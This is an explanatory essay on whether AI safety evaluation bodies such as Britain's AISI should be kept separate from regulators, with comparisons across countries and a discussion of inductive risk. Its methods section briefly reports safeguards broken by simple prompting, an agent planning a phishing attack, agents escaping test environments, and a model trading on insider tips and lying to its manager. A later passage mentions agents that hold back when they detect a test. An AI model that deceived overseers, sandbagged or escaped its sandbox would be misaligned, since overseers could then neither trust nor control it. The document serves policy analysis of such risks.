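# Separating technical AI safety evaluation from regulatory decisions

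## What an AI safety evaluation body does and how it differs from a regulator

An AI safety evaluation body is a technical organisation, usually part of a government, that tests advanced AI models and reports what it finds. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules, and it can demand information from a company, fine it or stop a release. Britain opened the first state-backed evaluation body for advanced AI in November 2023, and ministers kept it separate from regulation from the start. They told Parliament in its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the "Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation."

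The institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year, but it still has no legal powers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reopened the question of whether Britain can continue with this arrangement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, praises the institute's work and lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to halt the deployment of a model.

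"AI safety" is a loose term. The parliamentary briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) uses it broadly for ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to mitigate them. Testing can help identify the risks and estimate how likely they are. How to respond also depends on which risks people are willing to accept, and testing can't determine that.

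### No "safe" label and no release decisions

Ministers also said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

The refusal to call anything safe has a scientific reason. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is unable to. If testers fail to get useful help with a pathogen from a model, the model may lack the knowledge, or a more patient person might succeed by asking better questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called this the "evaluation-capability gap", listed it as a possible research topic for the institute, and conceded that evaluations might not establish a system's full capabilities or show that its safeguards work.

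Three years later the institute is still cautious. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports its view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The article also reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The institute describes the state of the methods and a politician decides what to ask other countries for, which is roughly the division of labour intended in the founding paper.

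In a description of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) said that it gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and that developers remain accountable for release decisions. It called itself a secondary check in addition to whatever the developer does. AISI therefore has no power to refuse permission for a release, and a company cannot present an AISI test as approval. The absence of a warning is also little evidence on its own that a model is safe, because the institute lacked the capacity to test every model. It chose which models to test by estimated risk, using rough proxies such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

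The institute has no legal power over developers' decisions, but it often talks to the people who make them. Its founding paper set out the government's hope that companies would respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified risks. The AI Security Institute now describes its close work with developers as a way to "support their safety-related decisions".

### What a safety evaluation measures

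The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties". It meant four groups of properties: abilities that would help someone misuse the system, such as skill in cyber-attacks or chemistry; effects on society, such as manipulation or biased output; the strength of the system's safeguards and security; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself.

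The AI Safety Institute used four techniques, and its early experiments show how each works. Those experiments tested models from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the methods are still worth understanding.

The technique that needs the fewest resources is an automated question set. The institute's researchers asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such tests are broad but shallow, and testers use them to decide what to examine more closely.

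In red-teaming, experts probe what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. The institute, working with the British firm Faculty AI, found that basic prompting immediately broke the safeguards of deployed models. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours and required fairly little skill.

A human uplift study tests whether a model gives a person with bad intentions more help than the tools they already have, such as a search engine. This is closer to what a government wants to know than a raw score is, since a model that recites freely available facts may add little danger. The institute's early comparisons were mixed. Models and search engines often supplied about the same information. In some cases a model could also coach the user and troubleshoot, but in others it was wrong and might have set a novice back.

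Agent evaluations give a model a goal and tools and watch what it does. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told an agent to steal the login details of a volunteer student. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from. Agents have become much more capable since then, and by November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was citing incidents in which they had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

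### Five jobs between a test and a decision

For a public authority to control a dangerous model, somebody has to do five jobs: measure the model, judge the risk, set a threshold, decide on release and enforce the decision. People who argue about whether AISI should "have teeth" often have different jobs in mind, so it helps to follow one case through all five.

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and lets AISI test it before release. The testers find that novices using the model get noticeably further through a simulated cyber-attack than novices using a search engine.

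Finding that out is the measurement. AISI does it, and so does the developer, whose own teams run similar tests.

Next, somebody has to judge how many people would want to use the model this way, whether ordinary defences would stop them, and how bad a success would be. The test doesn't measure these things. Measuring and judging together make up risk assessment, which means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. AISI does part of the judging and can draw on the security services' knowledge. The developer makes its own judgement, which may differ from AISI's.

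It is easy to overestimate what a measurement reveals about risk, as two examples from the AI Safety Institute's early work show. In the first, the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits split a cyber-attack into separate tasks and compared models with human experts on each one. The result suggested that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. But the study relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not show how much difference a model makes. In the second, Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI systems, had a model manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure. The model traded on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager afterwards. The institute cautioned that one demonstration supports no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in real use.

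A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which some action is required. No public body in Britain has set one for the cyber-attack case, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among the gaps it identified. Any threshold that exists is the developer's own, written into its safety policy, and the developer also decides whether to release the model. If AISI thinks the model is too dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, nobody has a power designed to stop the release. AISI can warn ministers, who can try to persuade the developer.

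Setting the threshold, deciding on release and enforcing the decision are part of risk management, which means deciding what to do about a risk, including how much of it to accept. The usual argument for separation is that scientists should be responsible for risk assessment, and people who answer to voters for risk management. The MPs likewise argued that the government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept.

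Technical evaluation and regulation are hard to separate when setting a threshold. Choosing how much harm to tolerate is a political question, but a usable threshold must also name a test and a score, and only people who understand the tests can say which score corresponds to which danger. Whoever designs the test therefore influences the rule. The founding paper avoided this problem by stating that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment. That is accurate, since a test has no pass mark until somebody sets one, but it leaves open who should set it.

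### The institute's three functions and its tools for governance

Developers were already testing their own models in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the state needed to test them too because companies' safety research followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The department gave the institute three functions in response.

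The institute was to have three functions: evaluation, research into better evaluations and safer ways of building AI, and information exchange. It was to act as a go-between because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies can tell one another, and the companies had few clear channels for sharing information with the government. The paper suggested that the institute might help set up a process for the public to report harms, a process for companies to disclose information about their systems, and a panel of outside experts to contribute to risk assessment. It noted that several of these ideas had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety.

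All of this was voluntary, including the disclosure of information that regulators in many industries would require. Under the paper, the institute was to support a disclosure process only "where not provided by existing regulatory bodies". For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, much therefore depended on goodwill.

The research function also included building technical tools for governance and regulation. Examples were secure methods to fine-tune models on sensitive data (fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data), platforms for gathering public input into training and risk assessment, and techniques for finding bias in training data. A longer list added methods to verify that a system complies with a country's rules. These were "possible examples" of projects the institute "may pursue", not promises. But they show that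 ministers expected a body with no say in regulation to build some of the tools that regulators would use.

### Where evaluation bodies sit in government

Other governments quickly copied the British design. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They thought the lack of powers had helped, because it spared the institutes the procedures that come with authority over companies, as well as much of the politics, and let them stay small and staffed largely by experts.

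Araujo and colleagues observed, however, that the institutes' position inside government had probably helped them negotiate access to models, since companies that refused to cooperate risked stronger enforcement later. If so, even a purely advisory body gets some of its leverage from a regulator that may not exist yet. They also counted standards, meaning guidelines and protocols for how companies should work, among the core functions of the first wave of institutes, and called them more prescriptive than research. An early American draft, for example, went beyond measurement by giving developers voluntary guidance on how to define risk thresholds.

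The European Union's AI Office does much of what the other institutes do and has a unit for AI safety, but unlike them it is also a regulator, with legal powers under the EU AI Act.

| Jurisdiction | Body and its place in government | Powers over AI companies | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, under the Cabinet Office | None; companies give access voluntarily | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 |
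| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in the Department of Commerce | Works through voluntary agreements and standards | NIST, 2026 |
| EU | AI Office, in the European Commission | Regulator under the EU AI Act | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the economy ministry | None | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |
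| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing body with a new safety role | Unclear; mainly research | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, still at the planning stage | Unclear; evaluations planned | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear; evaluations, research and innovation | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |
| China | AI Safety Network, a group of organisations with weak links to government | None apparent | Araujo and colleagues, October 2024 |

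South Korea opened an institute in November 2024, and India and Australia announced theirs in January and November 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. The institutes differ in their work. Japan's planned to rely on evaluations from its partners and do no research and development of its own, whereas Britain's had already published substantial test results by 2024.

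The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its access depends on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The White House also has a voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August 2026 but had not released when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month.

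An evaluation body can lack regulatory powers and still be close to politics. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had CAISSI officials report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In Britain, *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would move in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, which was also given the job of spreading AI through the public sector. AISI's vice-chair also advises the prime minister's new AI Taskforce on security. These arrangements may well get test results to the right people faster, but they also show that a body can be separate from regulation without being independent of government.

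There are three main positions on how such bodies should relate to regulation. The first is that the evaluator should remain an adviser with no say in regulation, so that it can concentrate on the science and on good relations with the companies whose models it needs. The second is that one body should both test models and decide what happens to them, so that the people who understand a danger can act on it. The third is that the evaluator should stay separate but be paired with a regulator with legal powers to obtain access, set thresholds and stop a release.

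## The case for an evaluation body with no say in regulation

The people who set up the British and American institutes have publicly explained why they gave them no regulatory powers. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who created AISI, gave her reasons to MPs a month after it opened, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, gave hers in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. AISI's leaders and outside supporters have added further reasons. Together they make six arguments, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

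### Companies may show more to a tester that cannot punish them

A tester needs things that only the developer can supply, such as early access to a model, a version with its safeguards switched off, or a frank account of what went wrong in training. The developer has a lot of discretion over how much to share, and will probably share less if the material could later justify a fine or a blocked release.

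Suppose a company notices that its new model sometimes hides its actions from the people supervising it. A research partner might help find the cause, but a regulator might delay the release for months, so the company's lawyers would advise it to give the regulator only what the law requires.

Kelly described the companies as "eager to work with us" and, according to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024), told an industry audience that the institute did not mean to slow AI adoption. NIST, its parent agency, presented its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as collaborative research, with feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, academia and civil society, argues that turning Britain's AISI into a regulator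 would "threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body".

When access is voluntary, a company can stop providing it. Under the heading "Testing without teeth", the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it requested. Other governments can also interfere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which regained access after 17 days.

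Defenders can plausibly reply that a law can force a company to hand over a document or a login but can't do much to make it helpful. This doesn't show that companies are candid because the evaluator lacks powers. AISI is part of the government and briefs ministers, so it can pass on what a company tells it to people who do have power. AISI can also harm a company by publishing. According to the think tank CEPA, AISI took less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Mythos to publish a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The rules on what the evaluator can disclose may therefore be what reassures a company, and a government could write such rules for an evaluator with or without powers.

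Comparing AISI with the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, could settle much of this, because many of the same companies deal with both. If companies' candour depends on not being punished for it, they should give AISI earlier and deeper access than they give the AI Office and, above all, volunteer more bad news to AISI.

### Testers who do not own the decision have less reason to shade the result

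When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute, it promised to stop AI developers "marking their own homework" (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The same worry applies to a regulator that does its own testing. If it allows a model onto the market and later finds that the model is dangerous, it is also finding that its own decision was a mistake.

Safety evaluations involve many judgement calls. Testers choose how many hours to spend attacking the safeguards, how skilled the volunteers in an uplift study should be, and when a partial success counts as a success. An evaluator who will also be blamed for the regulatory decision has a reason to lean towards reassurance, to protect an earlier approval, or towards alarm, to avoid blame for a disaster. An evaluator who only advises the regulator mostly has to worry about whether the findings are correct.

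In November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), gave the government a bleak assessment in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times quotes their view, which they called highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". A regulator that had approved the current models would have found that harder to write. But the letter did little to test AISI's independence, since Burnham himself asked AISI to publish it and used it to support his call for an international agreement.

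A body without powers also has a reason to soften its reports, because it depends on the companies for access to their future models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials asked for the weights of the leading models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and backed down when the companies refused. The officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told the magazine, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that this is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

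The best reply is that the government can remove this pressure without letting the tester decide anything. It could give AISI a legal right of access and protect it from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute recommends making AISI an independent body in law, on the model of the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. It also warns that the government never made its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent, as it had intended, and that this made the centre less effective. In a post on its first anniversary, AISI itself called the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing critical to giving it "the power and independence" it needed.

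Some industries have combined evaluation with regulation and others have separated them, and their record is the best evidence on whether combining them distorts evaluations. Within AI, one could compare what AISI tells a company privately with what it publishes, or compare its results with other testers' results on the same model. Outsiders can rarely do this now, because AISI often keeps its results confidential for security and commercial reasons.

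### How much risk to accept is a political choice

Suppose everyone accepts test results showing that a model would make serious cyber-attacks by novices somewhat more common, and would also help defenders repair a great deal of old software. Whether to allow its release still depends on how people weigh the attacks against the repairs. Expertise in cyber-attacks gives nobody special authority over that choice. The choice affects the whole public, so the public should be able to remove the people who make it.

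Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer and now its vice-chair, told TIME that there "aren't really legitimate sources" of such decisions apart from governments. Burnham takes the same view in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

One can accept all of this and still let experts decide individual cases. Legislatures regularly set an aim in law and leave its application to an appointed body, which answers to voters indirectly. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator, but it wants Parliament to leave technical details such as thresholds largely to departments, regulators and expert bodies, including AISI. In early 2025, TIME reported that AISI was already drawing up "capability thresholds" that could trigger stricter regulation.

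Britain has no statute that sets out how much risk from frontier models is acceptable, so Parliament has no standard that it could delegate to AISI to apply. If AISI blocked a release today, it would be choosing the standard as well as applying it. The democratic objection to letting AISI decide is therefore strong now, but it would weaken if Parliament wrote a standard into law.

No experiment can show who ought to decide whether a model is released, but it would help to know how often evaluators who agree about its test results still disagree about releasing it. If this happens often, much of the dispute is about values, and letting evaluators settle it would give them a political choice. Parliament would lose little by delegating the decision if such disagreements are rare.

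### The science of evaluation is too young for a pass or fail verdict

AISI's refusal to certify models as safe reflects the state of the science. Its leaders wrote in their anniversary post that no single test is enough, and Irving told TIME that the science is "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". He thought some of the experiments needed for more confidence could take place only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had then.

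Scientific modesty is only one reason for the refusal. A mistaken official pass can do harm, because users become less careful, other testers turn to other models, and the company can cite the certificate if something goes wrong. Writing a particular test into law would also give developers a reason to train their models to pass it, and the test would be slow to replace once it stopped being informative.

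However, companies release models anyway, and whoever decides on each release has to rely on the same immature science. At present, the developer decides. Weak evidence may call for caution, but it doesn't justify the state leaving the decision to the party with the most to gain from release.

Tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, so the immaturity of the science is a good argument against a power to certify models but a weaker one against a power to stop them. Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that stopping a model also requires a judgement about real use, and that false alarms would keep useful products off the market. Both points are true, but they concern how strong the evidence must be before a model is stopped, not whether the power to stop it should exist.

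Error rates would be the most useful evidence here. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. Before each release, it could record what it expects the model to be able to do, and later count the dangers it missed and its false alarms. If independent teams testing the same model also reached similar conclusions, a formal verdict would be easier to defend.

### A technical body can hire and change course faster than a regulator

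Kelly told CSIS that her institute was "not a regulatory organization" because frontier models are "so new and so dynamic that we really need to be nimble". Governments usually publish guidance and consider the job done, she said, but her institute would have to revise its guidance constantly as its research and testing produced new results. A regulator would find that difficult because it generally has to consult before it changes a rule, give reasons for its decisions and defend them on appeal.

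Donelan similarly told the committee that setting up a regulator from nothing takes a long time. She said officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years. The British institute had grown out of a task force and was already testing models.

Hiring was also part of the case. Donelan repeated a saying that the people who truly understand frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. AISI recruited several of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although it pays less than the private sector. Kelly hired Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training models on human feedback. Such researchers may prefer a scientific institute to an inspectorate, but nobody has shown that they do.

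AISI had other advantages that might explain its speed. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent", according to CEPA. Of these, only the freedom to operate has much to do with AISI's lack of regulatory powers. A government could also give a regulator money, political backing and the right to recruit quickly.

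Fast testing also achieves little if governments respond slowly. Leung told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that she is kept up at night by the speed of the technology relative to "institutions like governments that have to respond".

Supporters of separation can reasonably answer that the slow procedures exist because a regulator can coerce people, and that a fair state will not drop them to save time. Keeping the scientists in another organisation at least frees testing from those procedures. One could measure how much this helps by comparing how long AISI and the AI Office take to fill technical posts, how long their staff stay, and how many weeks they take to report on a model after receiving it.

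### One body can serve many regulators, and can start before there is a law

The same general-purpose model can answer medical questions, assess loan applications and write software for a power company. Donelan thought a standalone AI regulator would duplicate the work of the regulators already covering these sectors, and preferred to support them instead. Few of them could afford their own team to test frontier models. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute counted £10 million in government funding to build existing regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. It suggested that all the regulators could share AISI's tools, access and information. Kelly similarly thought her institute could work across the US government because it was not a regulator.

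An evaluation can be useful before any regulator acts on it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* defends voluntary government testing by citing an American evaluation that found more serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek than in comparable American models. Businesses could take extra precautions without waiting for a rule.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), used a historical example to argue for building expertise. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. The example supports his point that laws fail without expertise, but it gives less support to building expertise alone, because the four inspectors had a law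 to enforce and AISI's hundred or so specialists do not.

The shared-service idea has a further gap. Sector regulators oversee particular uses of AI, but some of the worst dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, do not belong to any one sector. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that such public-safety risks are a critical gap in the sector-by-sector approach. AISI can study these risks in detail but still have no regulator to advise.

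The idea also conflicts with the argument about candour. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators, partly so that regulators can hold developers to their safety commitments. A company that knows this has less reason to confide in AISI. AISI could partly solve this by sharing methods and general findings freely and passing on company-specific information only for purposes defined in law, as the Tony Blair Institute proposes. But as AISI becomes more useful to regulators, it can give companies less assurance that talking to it won't harm them.

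Useful evidence would be a list of decisions in which a hospital, energy or financial regulator relied on AISI's work. If there are few, it would also help to know whether the regulators lacked the powers to act on the findings, never received them, or had no use for them.

### Evaluators should not decide, or nobody needs to decide yet

Defenders of the British arrangement often make two separate claims together. One is that the people who test models should not decide what happens to those models. The other is that nobody in government needs the power to make that decision yet.

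The question of whether AISI should have regulatory power became entangled with the question of whether to legislate, because the same ministers defended the government's position on both in the same months. When Donelan appeared before the committee in December 2023, its chair, Greg Clark, pressed her on why the government would not pass even a one-clause bill requiring existing regulators to consider its own AI principles. She replied that ministers had to understand the risks first, that a law takes about a year while the next models would arrive within six months, and that AISI could evaluate models in the meantime. She was using AISI's ability to test models as a reason to wait for a law, and that argument did not depend on whether AISI should also have the power to make regulatory decisions.

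One can coherently support separating evaluation from regulation without supporting a delay in regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable, drawing on the work of research institutions, and it also wants new powers over frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute proposes a similar structure but is more cautious about timing. It would keep AISI out of regulation while Parliament placed binding risk-management and reporting duties on the best-resourced developers, and it thinks a new regulator may eventually be needed. The campaign group ControlAI rejects both separation and delay, and would turn AISI into a regulator with enforcement powers.

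Several of the arguments for separation also count against delaying regulation. If testers should not make regulatory decisions because they might skew their results, someone else has to make them. If those decisions belong to people who answer to voters, they should not be left to company executives, who make them as long as the government has no power to. The science is immature, which is a reason to postpone official verdicts on safety, but not a duty to report incidents or a right of access for testers, since neither depends on a standard for what counts as safe.

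Donelan's argument about speed supported delay in 2023, when a law would have arrived too late for the next models. It is much weaker now because, by her own estimate, Britain could have passed three laws, one after another, in the three years since. The argument about candour could support a longer delay if companies would stop talking to AISI as soon as any regulator existed that might receive its findings, even under strict confidentiality rules, but nobody has tested whether they would.

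Ministers have rarely defended delay as a permanent policy. Donelan told the MPs it was "obvious that every nation will eventually have to legislate", but when Clark asked her about a bill, she answered that the timing "has not been set". The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee, which had succeeded the MPs' committee in the AI debate, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his speech the following month he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". At the end of November Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked the companies to be transparent, but did not compel them. Anyone who wants to wait longer should be able to name the finding or event that would end the wait.

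## The case for one body that both tests and decides

Under the British arrangement, the specialists who know most about a dangerous model can describe the danger but can't order anyone to act on it. Supporters of combining the two jobs would let the organisation that employs those specialists also set the threshold and decide what happens to the model. Some of their reasons are practical, and another comes from a long-running argument in the philosophy of science that nobody can measure a danger without some judgement of how much danger matters.

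### Testing for a decision

An evaluation body that only advises has to guess what its readers need to know. In the earlier example of a model that helps novices carry out a simulated cyber-attack, researchers would want to know how much the model helps, and could spend months on a careful answer. An official deciding on release also needs to know whether the model still helps with the company's planned safeguards in place, whether one more safeguard would prevent this, and how soon freely available models will offer the same help. A body that has to make the decision itself is likely to design its tests around those questions, because it can't decide without the answers.

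Such a body can also insist on testing the version of a model that will be released. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank on data and AI, warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch" in which a company changes a model between testing and release. Small changes can override safety features, so the test results may not apply to the model people use. An adviser can only ask for the final version, but a body that controls release can refuse to consider any other and can order a new test after an update.

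Experts are also scarce. A separate regulator needs people who can read an evaluation critically, notice what the testers left out, and tell when a company's objection is sound. The evaluation body is trying to hire the same people. If it gets most of them, the regulator has to rely on summaries that it can't check. A government can avoid this by merging the technical body into the regulator, as France did in nuclear safety in 2025. But a merger doesn't create more experts, and a regulator that pays badly or hires slowly will be short of them whether or not it does its own testing.

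Supporters also say that findings should have consequences. When an adviser reports a danger, somebody in another organisation has to read the report, believe it and find the time to act. When the tester also decides, a bad result can lead straight to an order, and the company knows this before the test begins. This is a good argument for giving somebody the power to act, but it need not be the testers, because a separate regulator required to answer the evaluator's warnings by a fixed date would also give the findings consequences. The points about test design and expertise are better arguments for a merger.

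### Inductive risk

The usual case for separation assumes that scientists can measure a risk and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) attacked that assumption in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

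Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. A little algebra shows why values come into it. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger, and suppose for simplicity that correct calls cost nothing. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying quiet has an expected cost of *pM*. Raising the alarm is therefore better whenever

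*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the testers should raise the alarm when the probability that the model is dangerous passes 50%. If a missed danger is nineteen times as bad, they should raise it at 5%. Testers can estimate this probability by testing the model, but deciding how bad each mistake would be requires judging which harms matter and how much.

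This can change the main finding of an ordinary evaluation. Suppose testers give the model to 20 novices and a search engine to 20 others, and 8 people in the first group and 4 in the second complete the simulated attack. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 15% of the time. Many scientists call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%, so testers who follow that convention would report no significant effect. Yet their best estimate is that the model doubled the success rate, and a study this small would miss a real doubling from 20% to 40% more than half the time.

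The 5% convention limits false alarms but makes testers miss more dangers. That is an odd default for people whose job is to notice dangerous models, though it may suit an academic journal. Testers trade one kind of harm against another whether they pick a different figure or keep the convention without thinking about it.

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which holds that scientists face the same trade-off before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. One of her cases was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. The last review, which the paper industry paid for, found the fewest. Each time pathologists classify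 borderline tissue as cancerous or benign, they risk overstating or understating the danger. Officials who later use the total don't see these individual judgments.

AI testers make similar judgment calls. For example, an agent might find a weakness in a simulated company network, but the simulation crashes before the agent can exploit it. The testers can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or throw it out. In another run, the agent might give up halfway, either because it couldn't do the task or because it detected the test and held back. If the testers resolve every doubtful case in the same direction, they can change the final score a lot without breaking any rule.

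### Can evaluators report the uncertainty and leave the weighing to others?

Richard Jeffrey gave the classic reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can combine that probability with their own view of how bad the possible errors would be. In the formula above, the evaluator would supply *p* and ministers would supply *F* and *M*. For the study of 40 novices, the testers could publish the two success rates and the range of effects compatible with them, without using the word "significant".

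Rudner had anticipated this. A scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that the probability is 30%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. The point seems strictly right but not very damaging, because an evaluator can give a range, or several estimates under different assumptions, and a decision-maker can usually work with that.

Douglas's version is harder to answer because the judgements have already affected the score. The evaluator can handle the larger ones openly by publishing two scores, one counting doubtful runs as successes and the other counting them as failures, or by asking the regulator before testing which kind of error worries it more. Neither method works for the hundreds of small choices in a large evaluation, many of which the testers won't notice they are making. Some outputs also can't be expressed as probabilities. AISI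 either publishes a warning about a model or it doesn't, so even an adviser with no legal powers has to decide for itself when the evidence is strong enough to speak.

Testing involves value judgements, and a government can't remove them by moving the testers to a separate organisation. But this doesn't show that testers should decide on releases. Choosing how to count a crashed run involves a small value judgement, and being good at that doesn't entitle anyone to make the much larger judgement about release. If testers' values affect their results more than they realise, that could even be a reason to give them less power.

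Inductive risk better supports a narrower claim, that testers and deciders need to talk to each other about errors. Suppose the testers count every doubtful run as dangerous, and a regulator that doesn't know this adds its own safety margin. The result will be more cautious than either intended, or less cautious if each assumes the other has added the margin. A single organisation should notice such mismatches more easily, though two organisations could prevent them with a written protocol.

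Douglas also argued, most fully in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values can properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't properly serve as evidence. Any joined body would need this distinction. A tester may ask for another month of testing because a mistake could kill people, but may not conclude that a model is harmless because blocking it would be expensive. When the same organisation bears the cost of blocking the model, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether its testers kept to the distinction.

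### How the EU's AI Office tests and decides

The EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for both testing and regulatory decisions. Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to its AI Office. The Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the tester and the decider are legally the same body.

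An investigation would normally begin with the EU AI Office using its power under Article 91 to demand documents. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office can't judge whether a developer is meeting its duties without reliable information. The Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model.

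*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two reasons. The Office may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. In both cases, it must first consult the Board, a committee of member-state representatives.

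A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. The Office can investigate without an alert, since Article 92 names alerts only as a particular reason to investigate, and it doesn't have to act on the alerts it receives.

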